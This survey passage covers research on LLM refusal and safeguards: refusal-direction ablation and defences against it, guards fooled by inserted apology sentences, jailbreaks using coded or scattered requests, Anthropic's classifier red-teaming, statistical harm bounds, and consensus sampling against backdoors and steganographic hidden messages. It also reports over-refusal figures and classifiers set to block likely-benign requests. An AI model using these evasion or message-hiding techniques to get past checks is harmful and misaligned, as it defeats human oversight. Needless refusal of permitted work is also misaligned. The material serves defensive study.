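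*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each kind has its own direction in the model's activations, and the safety-related directions lie closer together. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a core set of features shared by all the kinds, while other features affect the style of the refusal.

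Coalson and Hong tested whether having more refusal directions makes refusal sturdier. In four models, erasing one well-chosen direction was enough to make the attack success rate jump, and the other directions did not compensate for its loss. Coalson and Hong therefore call ordinary refusal training fail-open, because the loss of one part lets harmful requests through.

One response is to make the direction harder to find. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits a model's weights so that the refusal signal travels in a disguised form, then corrects the later layers so they can still use it. After an attacker erased the apparent refusal direction in Llama-3-8B, the model's refusal score was 7.8 with the defence and 5.7 without it, compared with 10.0 for an untouched model. On Gemma-2-9B, the defence raised the score from −16.0 to −1.3, but the attack still weakened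 refusal considerably, and the model's accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 56% to 34%. The defence also fails against anyone who has a copy of the original weights.

### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong instead try to give the model several ways of refusing, each of which works without the others. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
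2. Build an operation that erases this direction and all the ones found earlier.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while that operation is running.

The old routes are blocked during training, so the model can lower its loss only by developing a new one. The next round finds and blocks that route too.

The erasing operation is a projection. Let h be the activations at some point in the model, and let Q_k be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the k directions found so far. Then

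MFA_k(h) = h − Q_k Q_kᵀ h

The name stands for multi-feature ablation. For example, if h = (3, 4, 2) in a three-dimensional space and the two directions found so far lie along the first two axes, then Q_k Q_kᵀ h is (3, 4, 0), and subtracting it from h leaves (0, 0, 2). Any refusal must then depend on what remains. The program applies this operation at every layer and every token.

The loss again has two parts. For a harmful request x with refusal y,

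L_safe = −Σ_t log f_θ(y_t | x, y_<t ; MFA_k)

where f_θ is the model in training, y_t is the refusal's token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it. This is the ordinary refusal loss, computed with the earlier directions erased. For a permitted request,

L_util = Σ_t KL( f_θ₀(· | x, y_<t) ‖ f_θ(· | x, y_<t) )

where f_θ₀ is the original model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two models give the next token the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. Nothing is erased in this part, so it holds the model close to its original behaviour on permitted requests. Training minimises L_safe + λ × L_util, and Coalson and Hong set λ to 1.

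The training ran for ten rounds on each of five open models, with 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 permitted ones. The original model wrote all the training responses, because responses from another model introduced differences in style that made the training less effective.

The main test used 200 harmful prompts from two public collections and six kinds of jailbreak. Three of the jailbreaks adapted to each defended model, and the other three used fixed templates or transformations. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful. The table gives the average success rate over the six attacks, the success rate of the most successful attack, and the share of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that each model answered.

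| Model | Average attack success, original | Average attack success, trained | Most successful attack, trained | Harmless questions answered, original | Harmless questions answered, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 21.5% | 100% | 76% |
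| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 94% | 96% |

The attack success rate averaged 1.6% across the trained models, and the reductions ranged from 90.3% to 97.3%. Four other training methods averaged between 2.1% and 11.1%. The best of these trains a model to resist disturbances to its activations. Its average was 0.44 percentage points higher, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

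Coalson and Hong report that their models complied with 88.5% of benign prompts, against 70.5% to 77.8% for the rivals. That figure is an average over ordinary requests and harder ones, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous. The trained models answered about 97% of the ordinary requests, almost as many as the original models did, but their compliance on the dangerous-sounding questions fell from 92% to 80%. The rivals did worse, but this is still a noticeable increase in over-refusal, and the trained Llama2-7B refused more than half of these questions.

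A separate experiment on Llama3-8B tested whether the new routes were independent. Erasing all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. For a comparison model, Coalson and Hong had erased only the latest direction in each round, and erasing its ten directions raised the rate to 97%. Jailbreaks also had trouble suppressing all the directions at once. Some cut the first two by more than half but affected the next three less.

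These results are good, but they come from tests with 200 prompts, six attacks and one judge, and the method gives no bound on how well a seventh attack could work. Attacks on Gemma2-9B succeeded 4.6% of the time on average, but one succeeded 21.5% of the time, and an attacker would choose that one. The training also does not prove that the model has no weaknesses left. The last five directions found in Llama3-8B were barely active on any of the prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse by some other mechanism that their search does not detect.

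The name "fail-closed" also slightly overstates what Coalson and Hong have built. Their method adds redundancy, but the model still complies by default. If an attack suppressed every one of these routes, the model would answer, whereas a truly fail-closed system would block the request.

### Losing refusal in later training

Companies and hobbyists often train open models further, to specialise them or give them a persona. Such training can weaken refusal even when nobody intends it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, measured this loss by scoring, from 0 to 100, how closely a modified model's activations on harmful requests still line up with the refusal direction of the official release.

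Huang and colleagues tested the score on 18 modified versions of three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. Versions with lower scores generally complied with more harmful requests, and the correlation between the score and the share of harmful requests that failed was 0.93. In pairwise comparisons, the safer version had the higher score 83% of the time.

Some models did not fit this pattern. One version of Llama, marketed as uncensored, complied with 94% of harmful requests, more than its activations suggested. A version of Gemma trained on another model's reasoning aligned less closely with the refusal direction than the official release did, yet it complied with only 8% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for the official release. The refusal direction is a useful warning sign, but a developer would still need to test the model's answers.

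Training a model to reason through problems before answering might be expected to help, since the model then has room to work out that a request is harmful. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found the opposite in the small open models they tested. Qwen3 has a switch that turns written reasoning on or off without changing the weights. At four model sizes, turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers:

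| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Paired tests found significant differences at the three smaller sizes. Because the weights are identical, the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, but it doesn't measure the effect of the training that taught the model to reason.

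To study the effect of training, Latif and colleagues used OLMo 3, whose developers publish versions from each stage. On one of two safety tests, the model gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of harmful requests before any tuning. After supervised fine-tuning as an ordinary assistant, the rate was 4.8%. It rose during the next stage and was 9.8% at the end of reinforcement learning. The reasoning version finished at 15.3%. The ordinary and reasoning versions also differ in their training data and objectives, so Latif and colleagues do not claim that reasoning caused the gap. The rise within the ordinary version shows that refusal, once trained, can weaken while developers are working on something else.

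### Guards that mistake an apology for safety

Training can also go wrong in the guards that developers add around a model. Many guards are trained on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, and they can pick up the wrong patterns from those labels.

Feng and colleagues examined two widely used training sets. In the first, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled "unharmful". In the second, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". A guard trained on such data can do well by treating refusal language as a sign of safety, even though a response can apologise and then supply the forbidden material anyway.

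To test for this, Feng and colleagues inserted a refusal sentence into responses known to be harmful, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tried three such sentences on nine guards from six families. When placed at the start, at least one of the three changed the verdict of the guard WildGuard-7B from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of the responses, compared with 0.7% for neutral sentences. In another test condition, the failure rate reached 59.4%. Smaller guards were generally easier to mislead than larger ones in the same family, which is a concern because developers like small guards for their low cost.

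Two guards trained on a different data set had failure rates of about 5%, close to their rates for neutral sentences. That data set includes 5,200 additional safe responses of more varied kinds, such as offers of alternative help and explanations of the danger. This suggests that the training data is the cause, although the guards differ in other ways too. Feng and colleagues also cut the average failure rate for sentences at the start from 16.4% to 3.4% without retraining, by switching off a small set of internal components in seven of the guards.

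A flaw that so many guards share is a concrete case of the overlapping errors that make stacked safeguards weaker than they look.

### Layered classifiers at Anthropic

The best evidence for empirical defences comes from Anthropic, which places trained classifiers around its Claude models. In the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the output as the model wrote it. Both learned from synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

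Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the earlier classifier defence. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through innocent-looking text, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the output. These methods also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one method and to 49% under another.

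The new system makes three changes. A single classifier now reads the answer together with the request, so that it can interpret coded language. A first stage that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more. The first stage is now a linear probe, which multiplies the model's own activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs almost no extra compute.

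A probe and the attack on the refusal direction both rely on the fact that a model's activations carry a simple, readable signal about harm. The probe reads this signal from outside the model, so suppressing the model's refusal does not automatically disable the probe. A probe and a separate classifier also share fewer errors than two separate classifiers do. The final system therefore combines the probe's and classifier's scores for suspicious exchanges, which gives it some of the independence that two similar guards lack.

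Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack successive versions with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
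|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100 |
| Single classifier for whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the last system, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that gets answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. During a one-month trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Running it adds about 1% to the computation.

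The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were no better than the two-stage version before it, 198,000 independent attempts would turn up at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the first generation, they would do so about 12% of the time. The number of vulnerabilities found also depends on who is attacking. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using considerable effort and automated tools.

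Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers covering cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block requests that were probably benign, letting a request through only if it looked very clearly safe. This amounts to refusal by default for these subjects. Blocked requests go to a less capable Claude model, which keeps some of the benefit of answering and reduces the possible harm.

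The wide margin also caught harmless requests. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had said fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger the switch. But an immunologist triggered it with standard cancer terminology, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" did too.

Despite the margin, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic says weaker models could produce everything the researchers obtained. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding.

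Anthropic has since been narrowing the margin. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes rewriting the rules behind the biology classifier and retraining it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85%. For Fable 5.1, ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reports 60% fewer false positives on cybersecurity, partly because Anthropic decided to allow searches for vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust.

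Testers inside and outside Anthropic had found no critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1 by its release. Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and aims to find serious jailbreaks before malicious users do. Each retraining changes the classifier, so the 198,000 attempts against the system that guarded Sonnet 4.5 are only indirect evidence about the one that now guards Fable 5.2.

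## Statistical bounds on how often a model produces harm

The paid attackers who tested Anthropic's classifiers chose their own methods, so their failed attempts don't establish an upper limit on how often the system fails. Establishing a limit requires a known procedure for drawing the test cases, which lets a tester use a finite number of outputs to make a claim about all the outputs the model might produce.

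### From a sample to a bound

A model responds harmfully to a fixed prompt, or to prompts from a fixed source, with unknown probability p. A tester draws n responses independently, and a labeller (a person, a word list or another model) marks x of them as harmful. The obvious estimate of p is x/n, but when x is zero this gives zero, which is too optimistic.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, gives a range for p instead. The tester first chooses α, the risk of a wrong answer that they will accept. The two ends of the interval solve

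Σ C(n, k) × p_lowᵏ × (1 − p_low)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2, summing over k from x to n

Σ C(n, k) × p_upᵏ × (1 − p_up)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2, summing over k from 0 to x

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The upper end is therefore the harm rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would happen with probability only α/2. The lower end is the rate at which a result as bad, or worse, would be equally unlikely. Whatever the true p is, the procedure produces an interval that contains it with probability at least 1 − α.

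If none of the n responses is harmful, the lower end is zero and the second sum has a single term, (1 − p_up)ⁿ = α/2. Solving for p_up gives

p_up = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

If none of n = 1,000 sampled responses is harmful, then with α = 0.01 the tester can be 99% confident that the harm rate is no higher than 1 − 0.005^0.001, or about 0.53%. Over a million uses, a rate of 0.53% would mean about 5,300 harmful responses, so the test cannot rule out thousands of them, though the true number could be zero.

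| Clean responses | Upper bound on harm rate, 99% confidence | Harmful responses this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2% | 51,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.53% | 5,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.053% | 530 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00053% | 5.3 |
| 5,300,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The tester also has to fix n in advance, because someone who stops sampling once the interval looks good enough will be wrong more often than α.

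The same calculation works for guards. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds the share of attacks missed by a guard that is itself a language model following a written prompt. If a guard catches all of 500 independently drawn attacks, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 0.6%. The paper uses the same data to choose among candidate prompts, which can make a prompt look safer than it is. Suppose 100 candidates each miss 1% of attacks and each is tested on 299 attacks. Each candidate has a 5% chance of catching every attack, so about five will do so by luck. A valid method must therefore require stronger evidence from each candidate.

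### Searching the tree of possible responses

When harm is rare, sampling usually finds none, so the lower end of the confidence interval for its rate stays at zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get a lower bound above zero that holds with certainty rather than at a confidence level.

For one prompt, all the responses a model could write form a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds a token, and each leaf is a finished response. The probability of a leaf is the product of the token probabilities along its path, and p, the probability of a harmful response, is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful leaves. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 128 tokens, the tree has 10⁶⁴⁰ leaves, which is too many to add up.

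But a program can add up the probabilities of the harmful leaves it has found so far. If it has found two, with probabilities 0.0003 and 0.0001, then p is at least 0.0004, because any other harmful leaf can only increase the total. The program reads these probabilities directly from the model, so there is no sampling error. Nazeri and colleagues require that once a partial response counts as harmful, no later token can make it harmless, so the program can stop at that point and count all the continuations at once.

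To find harmful leaves quickly, Nazeri and colleagues steer the search with a direction in the model's activations. They calculate it as Arditi and colleagues calculated the refusal direction, but from 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, which an unrestricted model writes. The score of a partial response y is

f(y) = ( b / length(y) + Σ cos(v, r_l(y)) ) × P(y | x)

where v is the harmful direction, r_l(y) is the model's activation at layer l, the sum runs over all the layers, and b is a constant that encourages the program to try short responses. The cosine is high when the activations point in the harmful direction. At each step, the program extends the partial response with the highest score by its 10 or 20 most likely next tokens. It spends half its budget this way and the other half on completing the most promising responses. If the direction is badly chosen, the search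 wastes effort, but the bound remains valid.

The table shows the results with 20 next tokens at temperature 1, where a model samples from its unaltered probabilities. Each method had a budget of 1,000 tokens, and the sampling intervals have 95% confidence.

| Model | Request | Certain lower bound from the tree | Interval from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Ingredients of an explosive, for an "authorised" person | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 to 28% |
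| Llama 3.2 3B | Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Software for hacking Wi-Fi | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ways to rob a bank | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ways to rob a bank | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.06% to 13.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Software for hacking Wi-Fi | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.7% to 23.5% |

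In the first five rows, only the tree search found a harmful response. In the last two, harm was common enough for sampling to find it, and sampling gave a far higher lower bound, by a factor of nearly 50 trillion in the final row. The tree search is therefore most useful when harm is too rare for sampling to find.

Even then, the bounds are too small to matter much in practice. At the rate guaranteed for Phi-4, a billion uses would produce 0.00003 harmful responses on average, and it was already clear that the probability was above zero. The harmful responses themselves are probably more useful than the bounds, because a developer can train against them. In one experiment, the search found that the model gave the forbidden answer after an odd token, "IAA", which had a low probability but always ranked in the top ten.

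A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. If a developer will tolerate one harmful response in a million, a lower bound of one in 100,000 proves that the model fails for the prompt being tested. A lower bound of 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ is under the limit, but it doesn't show that the model passes, because the unexplored part of the tree could contain much more harm.

### How long until the first harmful response

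A company that wants to limit how often someone can retry a prompt needs to know how many attempts it would take to get a harmful response. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, call this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling. If the labeller marks the j-th response to a prompt with Yʲ = 1 when it is harmful and 0 otherwise, then

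T = min { j ≥ 1 : Yʲ = 1 }

When the responses are independent, T can be calculated directly from p. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, for example, the chance that the first 105 responses are all harmless is 0.999¹⁰⁵, or about 90%. T also makes sense when each response depends on earlier ones, such as when a user asks a chatbot to try again.

Measuring T for a prompt with a harm rate of one in a million would take about a million responses. Davidov and colleagues instead predict a lower bound on T, and correct the prediction with data. They borrow from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with patients who leave a trial early, about whom a doctor knows only that they had survived until then. The method has three steps:

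1. Train a model to predict, for any prompt, how many responses it will probably yield before a harmful one.
2. Take a separate set of calibration prompts and sample responses to each until one is harmful or the budget for that prompt runs out. To save money, the program skips some prompts at random and gives more weight to similar ones that it keeps.
3. Work out how often the predicted bound was too high, and choose the least cautious setting that keeps this share within a target α, such as 10%.

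For a new prompt from the same source, the true T is then at least as large as the bound with a probability of at least

1 − α − √( (2γ² + 5) / m × ln(1/δ) )

where m is the number of calibration prompts, γ is the largest weight, and δ is the chance that the calibration data were misleading. With α at 10%, 20,000 calibration prompts, δ at 5% and γ at 1, the guarantee is 86.8%. If a tight budget pushes γ up to 10, it falls to about 72%. For this reason Davidov and colleagues choose which prompts to sample in a way that keeps the weights small.

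Tests of the method used 99,442 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection for measuring how readily models produce toxic text. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, wrote about 30 million completions, and a toxicity classifier labelled them. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target at every budget tested. Once calibrated, the method needs only one call to the prediction model for each new prompt, so a company could use it to flag a risky prompt before answering.

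However, the 90% is an average over prompts. If a tenth of all prompts concerned one subject, the bound could be wrong for every one of them and the method would still meet its target. A company also cannot assume that 90% of the bounds are right among the prompts with the highest bounds.

### BEAVER, C3LLM and Lumos

Several tools from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign extend these ideas. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) searches the same tree but bounds the harm rate from both sides. It always extends the most probable unfinished response and tracks how much of the probability falls on harmful, harmless and unresolved responses. If 12% is harmful, 70% harmless and 18% unresolved, the harm rate must lie between 12% and 30%.

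BEAVER can therefore certify that a prompt is safe, which the lower bounds of Nazeri and colleagues cannot do. Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 prompts designed to draw toxic text from Gemma-3-12B. With the same budget per prompt, BEAVER certified 47 as risky and the other method 20. But "safe" here means only that the chance of a violation is at most 10%, which is far too high for any serious harm. The responses were also limited to 16 or 32 tokens, because the tree grows so quickly. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies with closed models rarely share in full.

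*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies whole conversations. Its tool, C3LLM, starts from a forbidden goal and builds a network of 100 related questions, linking those with similar meanings. It then draws conversations from the network at random, has GPT-4o judge whether any answer gives away the forbidden information, and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability that a conversation leaks it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) generalises this into a programming language. A tester describes a family of prompts, which can include images, and the software draws independent samples from it.

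| Tool | What it certifies | Type of guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | Harm rate for one prompt, and the share of risky prompts in a family | Certain for each prompt, statistical across prompts | At least 42% of adversarial prompts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models |
| C3LLM | Chance that a random conversation leads to a catastrophic answer | Statistical | At least 72% for DeepSeek-R1 in the median cybercrime scenario, in the most damaging type of conversation |
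| Lumos | Any behaviour a tester can describe as a program | Statistical | At least 90% of Qwen-VL's answers were unsafe for right turns in the rain |

All three examples show that a model is unsafe. This is easier than certifying that a model is safe, because when a failure is common, a few dozen samples are enough to show that it is.

### Certified defences against altered prompts

An earlier line of work tried to certify the filter that screens prompts instead of measuring how often the model produces harm. In 2023, a popular kind of jailbreak added a string of nonsense tokens to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) proposed erase-and-check in response. A filter checks the prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter classifies any of these versions as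 harmful, the procedure blocks the prompt.

The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, no choice of added tokens will get it through. The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which can be measured without running an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure certifiably detected 92% of harmful requests against suffixes of up to 20 tokens and passed 97% of harmless requests.

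Kumar and colleagues extended the guarantee to a block of tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt and to single tokens scattered throughout it, but these extensions require many more checks. For a 30-token prompt, the filter must check 20 shortened versions to cover suffixes of up to 20 tokens, at most 600 to cover inserted blocks of that length, and about 768,000 to cover six scattered tokens. In their tests, a small, fast classifier took an average of 28 seconds per prompt for six scattered tokens. Each extra check also gives the filter another chance to misjudge a harmless prompt.

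The guarantee covers only prompts that contain the original request intact, so an attacker can avoid it by rewording the request, wrapping it in a story or spreading it over several messages. It also doesn't cover the 8% of plain requests that Llama 2 failed to recognise as harmful.

Later work has tried to make the assumptions more realistic. SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, randomly alters several copies of a prompt and follows the majority result. Its original certificate relied on the assumption that changing a few characters always breaks an attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* instead allows a small probability that the attack survives, which the defender estimates from data on real attacks. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) covers conversations. If a defence guarantees 90% safety per turn, multiplying the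 guarantees gives only 35% over ten turns. The paper divides a conversation into types of state, bounds the safety of staying in each and of moving between them, and gives a guarantee about twice as high as the simple product. Emde and colleagues' domain certificate needs no limit on how the attacker alters a prompt.

### Testing the assumptions

These bounds cover only the responses that the labeller would call harmful. If the labeller catches 80% of harmful responses, the 0.53% bound from a thousand responses labelled harmless rises to 0.66%, and if it catches only 20%, the bound rises to 2.6%. Testers seldom know what share their labeller catches, and that share may be lowest for the unusual responses that matter most.

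Counting harmless responses as harmful distorts lower bounds. In most of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained any word from a short list. For the bank robbery question in the sixth row of the table, the list included "gun" and "fire", which could easily appear in a refusal. Some of the "harmful" answers about nitroglycerin listed nitroglycerin, under another name, as an ingredient. Wadhwa and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that benchmarks and red teams use the same labellers, so unreliable labels undermine ordinary testing just as much. That is true, but readers are more likely to forget the role of the labeller when the result is called a certificate.

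The prompts also have to resemble real use. Suppose the 0.53% bound holds for the kinds of prompts a tester sampled, but 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the sample, and the model fails on half of those. The overall harm rate could then be about 1%, nearly twice the bound. The rate can also depend on settings such as temperature. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to a single prompt, they found no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.

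Attackers are a harder problem because they do not pick prompts at random. For Claude Sonnet 4 in cybercrime scenarios, Wang and colleagues found a median interval of 2.8% to 20.5% when questions came in random order, some with a jailbreak attached. The interval was 19.5% to 46.7% when the choice of each question depended on whether the model had refused the previous one. Each interval is valid only for its own type of conversation, and neither limits what a cleverer attacker could achieve. Wang and colleagues accept that a catastrophic conversation exists for any model, so they measure only how common such conversations are. Other methods are meant to control the risk of a single decision, either by requiring several models to agree on an answer or by bounding the harm of a proposed action.

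The main obstacle to bounding the rate of rare harms is the number of samples needed. C3LLM draws 50 conversations per scenario, so even a model that produced no harm in any of them would get an upper bound of 7.1%. To show with 99% confidence that the harm rate is below one in a million, a tester needs 5.3 million responses, none of them harmful. At half a minute each, one person would need about 22 years of full-time work to label them. An automatic labeller is faster, but it must be right almost every time, since a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 53 false alarms and push the bound far above one in a million. The result also covers only the version of the model that was tested, so the developer must repeat the test after each round of training.

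## Answering only when several models agree

Statistical bounds count only the harm that a labeller recognises, so they miss harms that a labeller cannot detect. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a procedure for these cases that gives the same prompt to several models and returns an answer only if enough of them were reasonably likely to write it. Kalai and colleagues prove that the procedure is at most a fixed number of times as risky as the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which models those are.

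### Harms that inspection can miss

A model can use steganography to hide a message in an ordinary-looking text or picture. The model usually has several plausible tokens to choose from at each step, and a secret key can steer those choices to encode a message that anyone with the key can read. In an ideal scheme, the outputs averaged over all possible keys have exactly the same distribution as the model's normal outputs, so an inspector without the key cannot detect the message. Working schemes use pseudorandom keys, and researchers have proved that no efficient test can distinguish these outputs from normal ones. Paraphrasing a text often destroys a hidden message, but some newer schemes survive it.

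Code has a similar problem, because a long program can contain a deliberate security hole that looks like ordinary code. Kalai and colleagues cite Fred Cohen's 1987 result on viruses, which implies that no general method can find every such flaw. They also give an example from cryptography, the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US standards agency NIST standardised and which seemed the most elegant option available. Years later it emerged that the National Security Agency had built in a backdoor.

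These results mean that a clean inspection cannot prove that nothing is hidden. Inspection is still useful, since reviewers find many planted flaws.

Consensus sampling uses information that a reviewer lacks: the probability that each model would produce a given output. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Adam Kalai (2025) points out that a person can't look at a picture of a cat and state the probability that they would have drawn exactly that cat. An AI model can do this for its own outputs by multiplying its token probabilities. If one model has hidden a credit card number in a normal-looking picture, it gives that exact picture a far higher probability than the other models do.

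### The procedure

The operator chooses k models and two other numbers. One is s, the number of models that the operator assumes to be safe, and the other is R, the maximum number of rounds. Let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to the prompt. In each round, the program does the following:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer y. This is the same as drawing y from the average of the k distributions.
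2. Compute the probability of y under every model and sort the k results.
3. Return y with probability

a(y) = (mean of the s smallest probabilities) / (mean of all k probabilities)

If the program does not return y, it discards it and starts another round. After R failed rounds, it abstains.

When all the models assign y the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the program always returns y. When only one model assigns y a high probability, the ratio is close to zero.

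Suppose there are three models, the operator assumes that two are safe, and R is 10. One unsafe output has probability 0.5 under the first model and 0.0001 under each of the others. The mean of the three probabilities is about 0.1667 and the mean of the two smallest is 0.0001, so the ratio is about 0.0006. The program therefore drafts this output in about one round in six but accepts about six of every 10,000 such drafts. The chance of returning it in any one round is 0.1667 × 0.0006, or 0.0001, and over ten rounds it is at most 0.001. Sampling from one of the three models, picked at random, would produce the unsafe output about 17% of the time.

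### Why the bound holds

Let f(y) be the mean of all k probabilities and g(y) the mean of the s smallest. The program drafts y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y) / f(y), so the chance of returning y in one round is

f(y) × g(y) / f(y) = g(y)

The f(y) cancels, so no matter how likely a malicious model is to produce an output, it cannot raise the chance of returning that output above the limit set by the s models least likely to produce it.

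Now let U be any set of unsafe outputs. The chance of returning something in U in one round is the sum of g(y) over U. For each y, the mean of the s smallest probabilities is no larger than the mean over any particular s models. It is therefore no larger than the mean over the s models with the lowest total risk, meaning the lowest probability of producing anything in U. The chance of an event happening in at least one of R rounds is at most R times its chance in one round. Together these give

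P(unsafe answer) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

The bound holds for every set U at once, so nobody has to define or recognise harm. The operator also doesn't need to know which models are safe. This is an advantage over Emde and colleagues' VALID, which requires the designer to trust its guide model.

The theorem is especially useful against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on one particular prompt. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models to defeat the procedure.

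The bound depends heavily on s. If two of the three models in the example gave the unsafe output a probability of 0.5, the two smallest probabilities would be 0.0001 and 0.5. Their mean is about 0.25, so the program would return the output in about a quarter of rounds. Setting s to 1 would bring that rate back to 0.0001, but a single malicious model could then make the program abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the other models write.

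The probabilities must also be accurate. If a malicious model produced the unsafe output half the time but reported a probability of 0.0001, the program would compute a ratio of 1 and accept every draft. The operator therefore needs to run the models and calculate the probabilities itself, which most buyers of commercial AI services cannot do.

### How often the program abstains

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all possible answers, which is the chance that a single round returns something. It measures how much the models overlap. The program abstains with probability

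(1 − Z)ᴿ

With R at 10, it abstains about 3% of the time if Z is 0.3 and about 90% of the time if Z is 0.01. Reducing the 90% abstention rate to 3% would take about 350 rounds, and the risk bound would then be 350 times the safe models' average instead of ten times.

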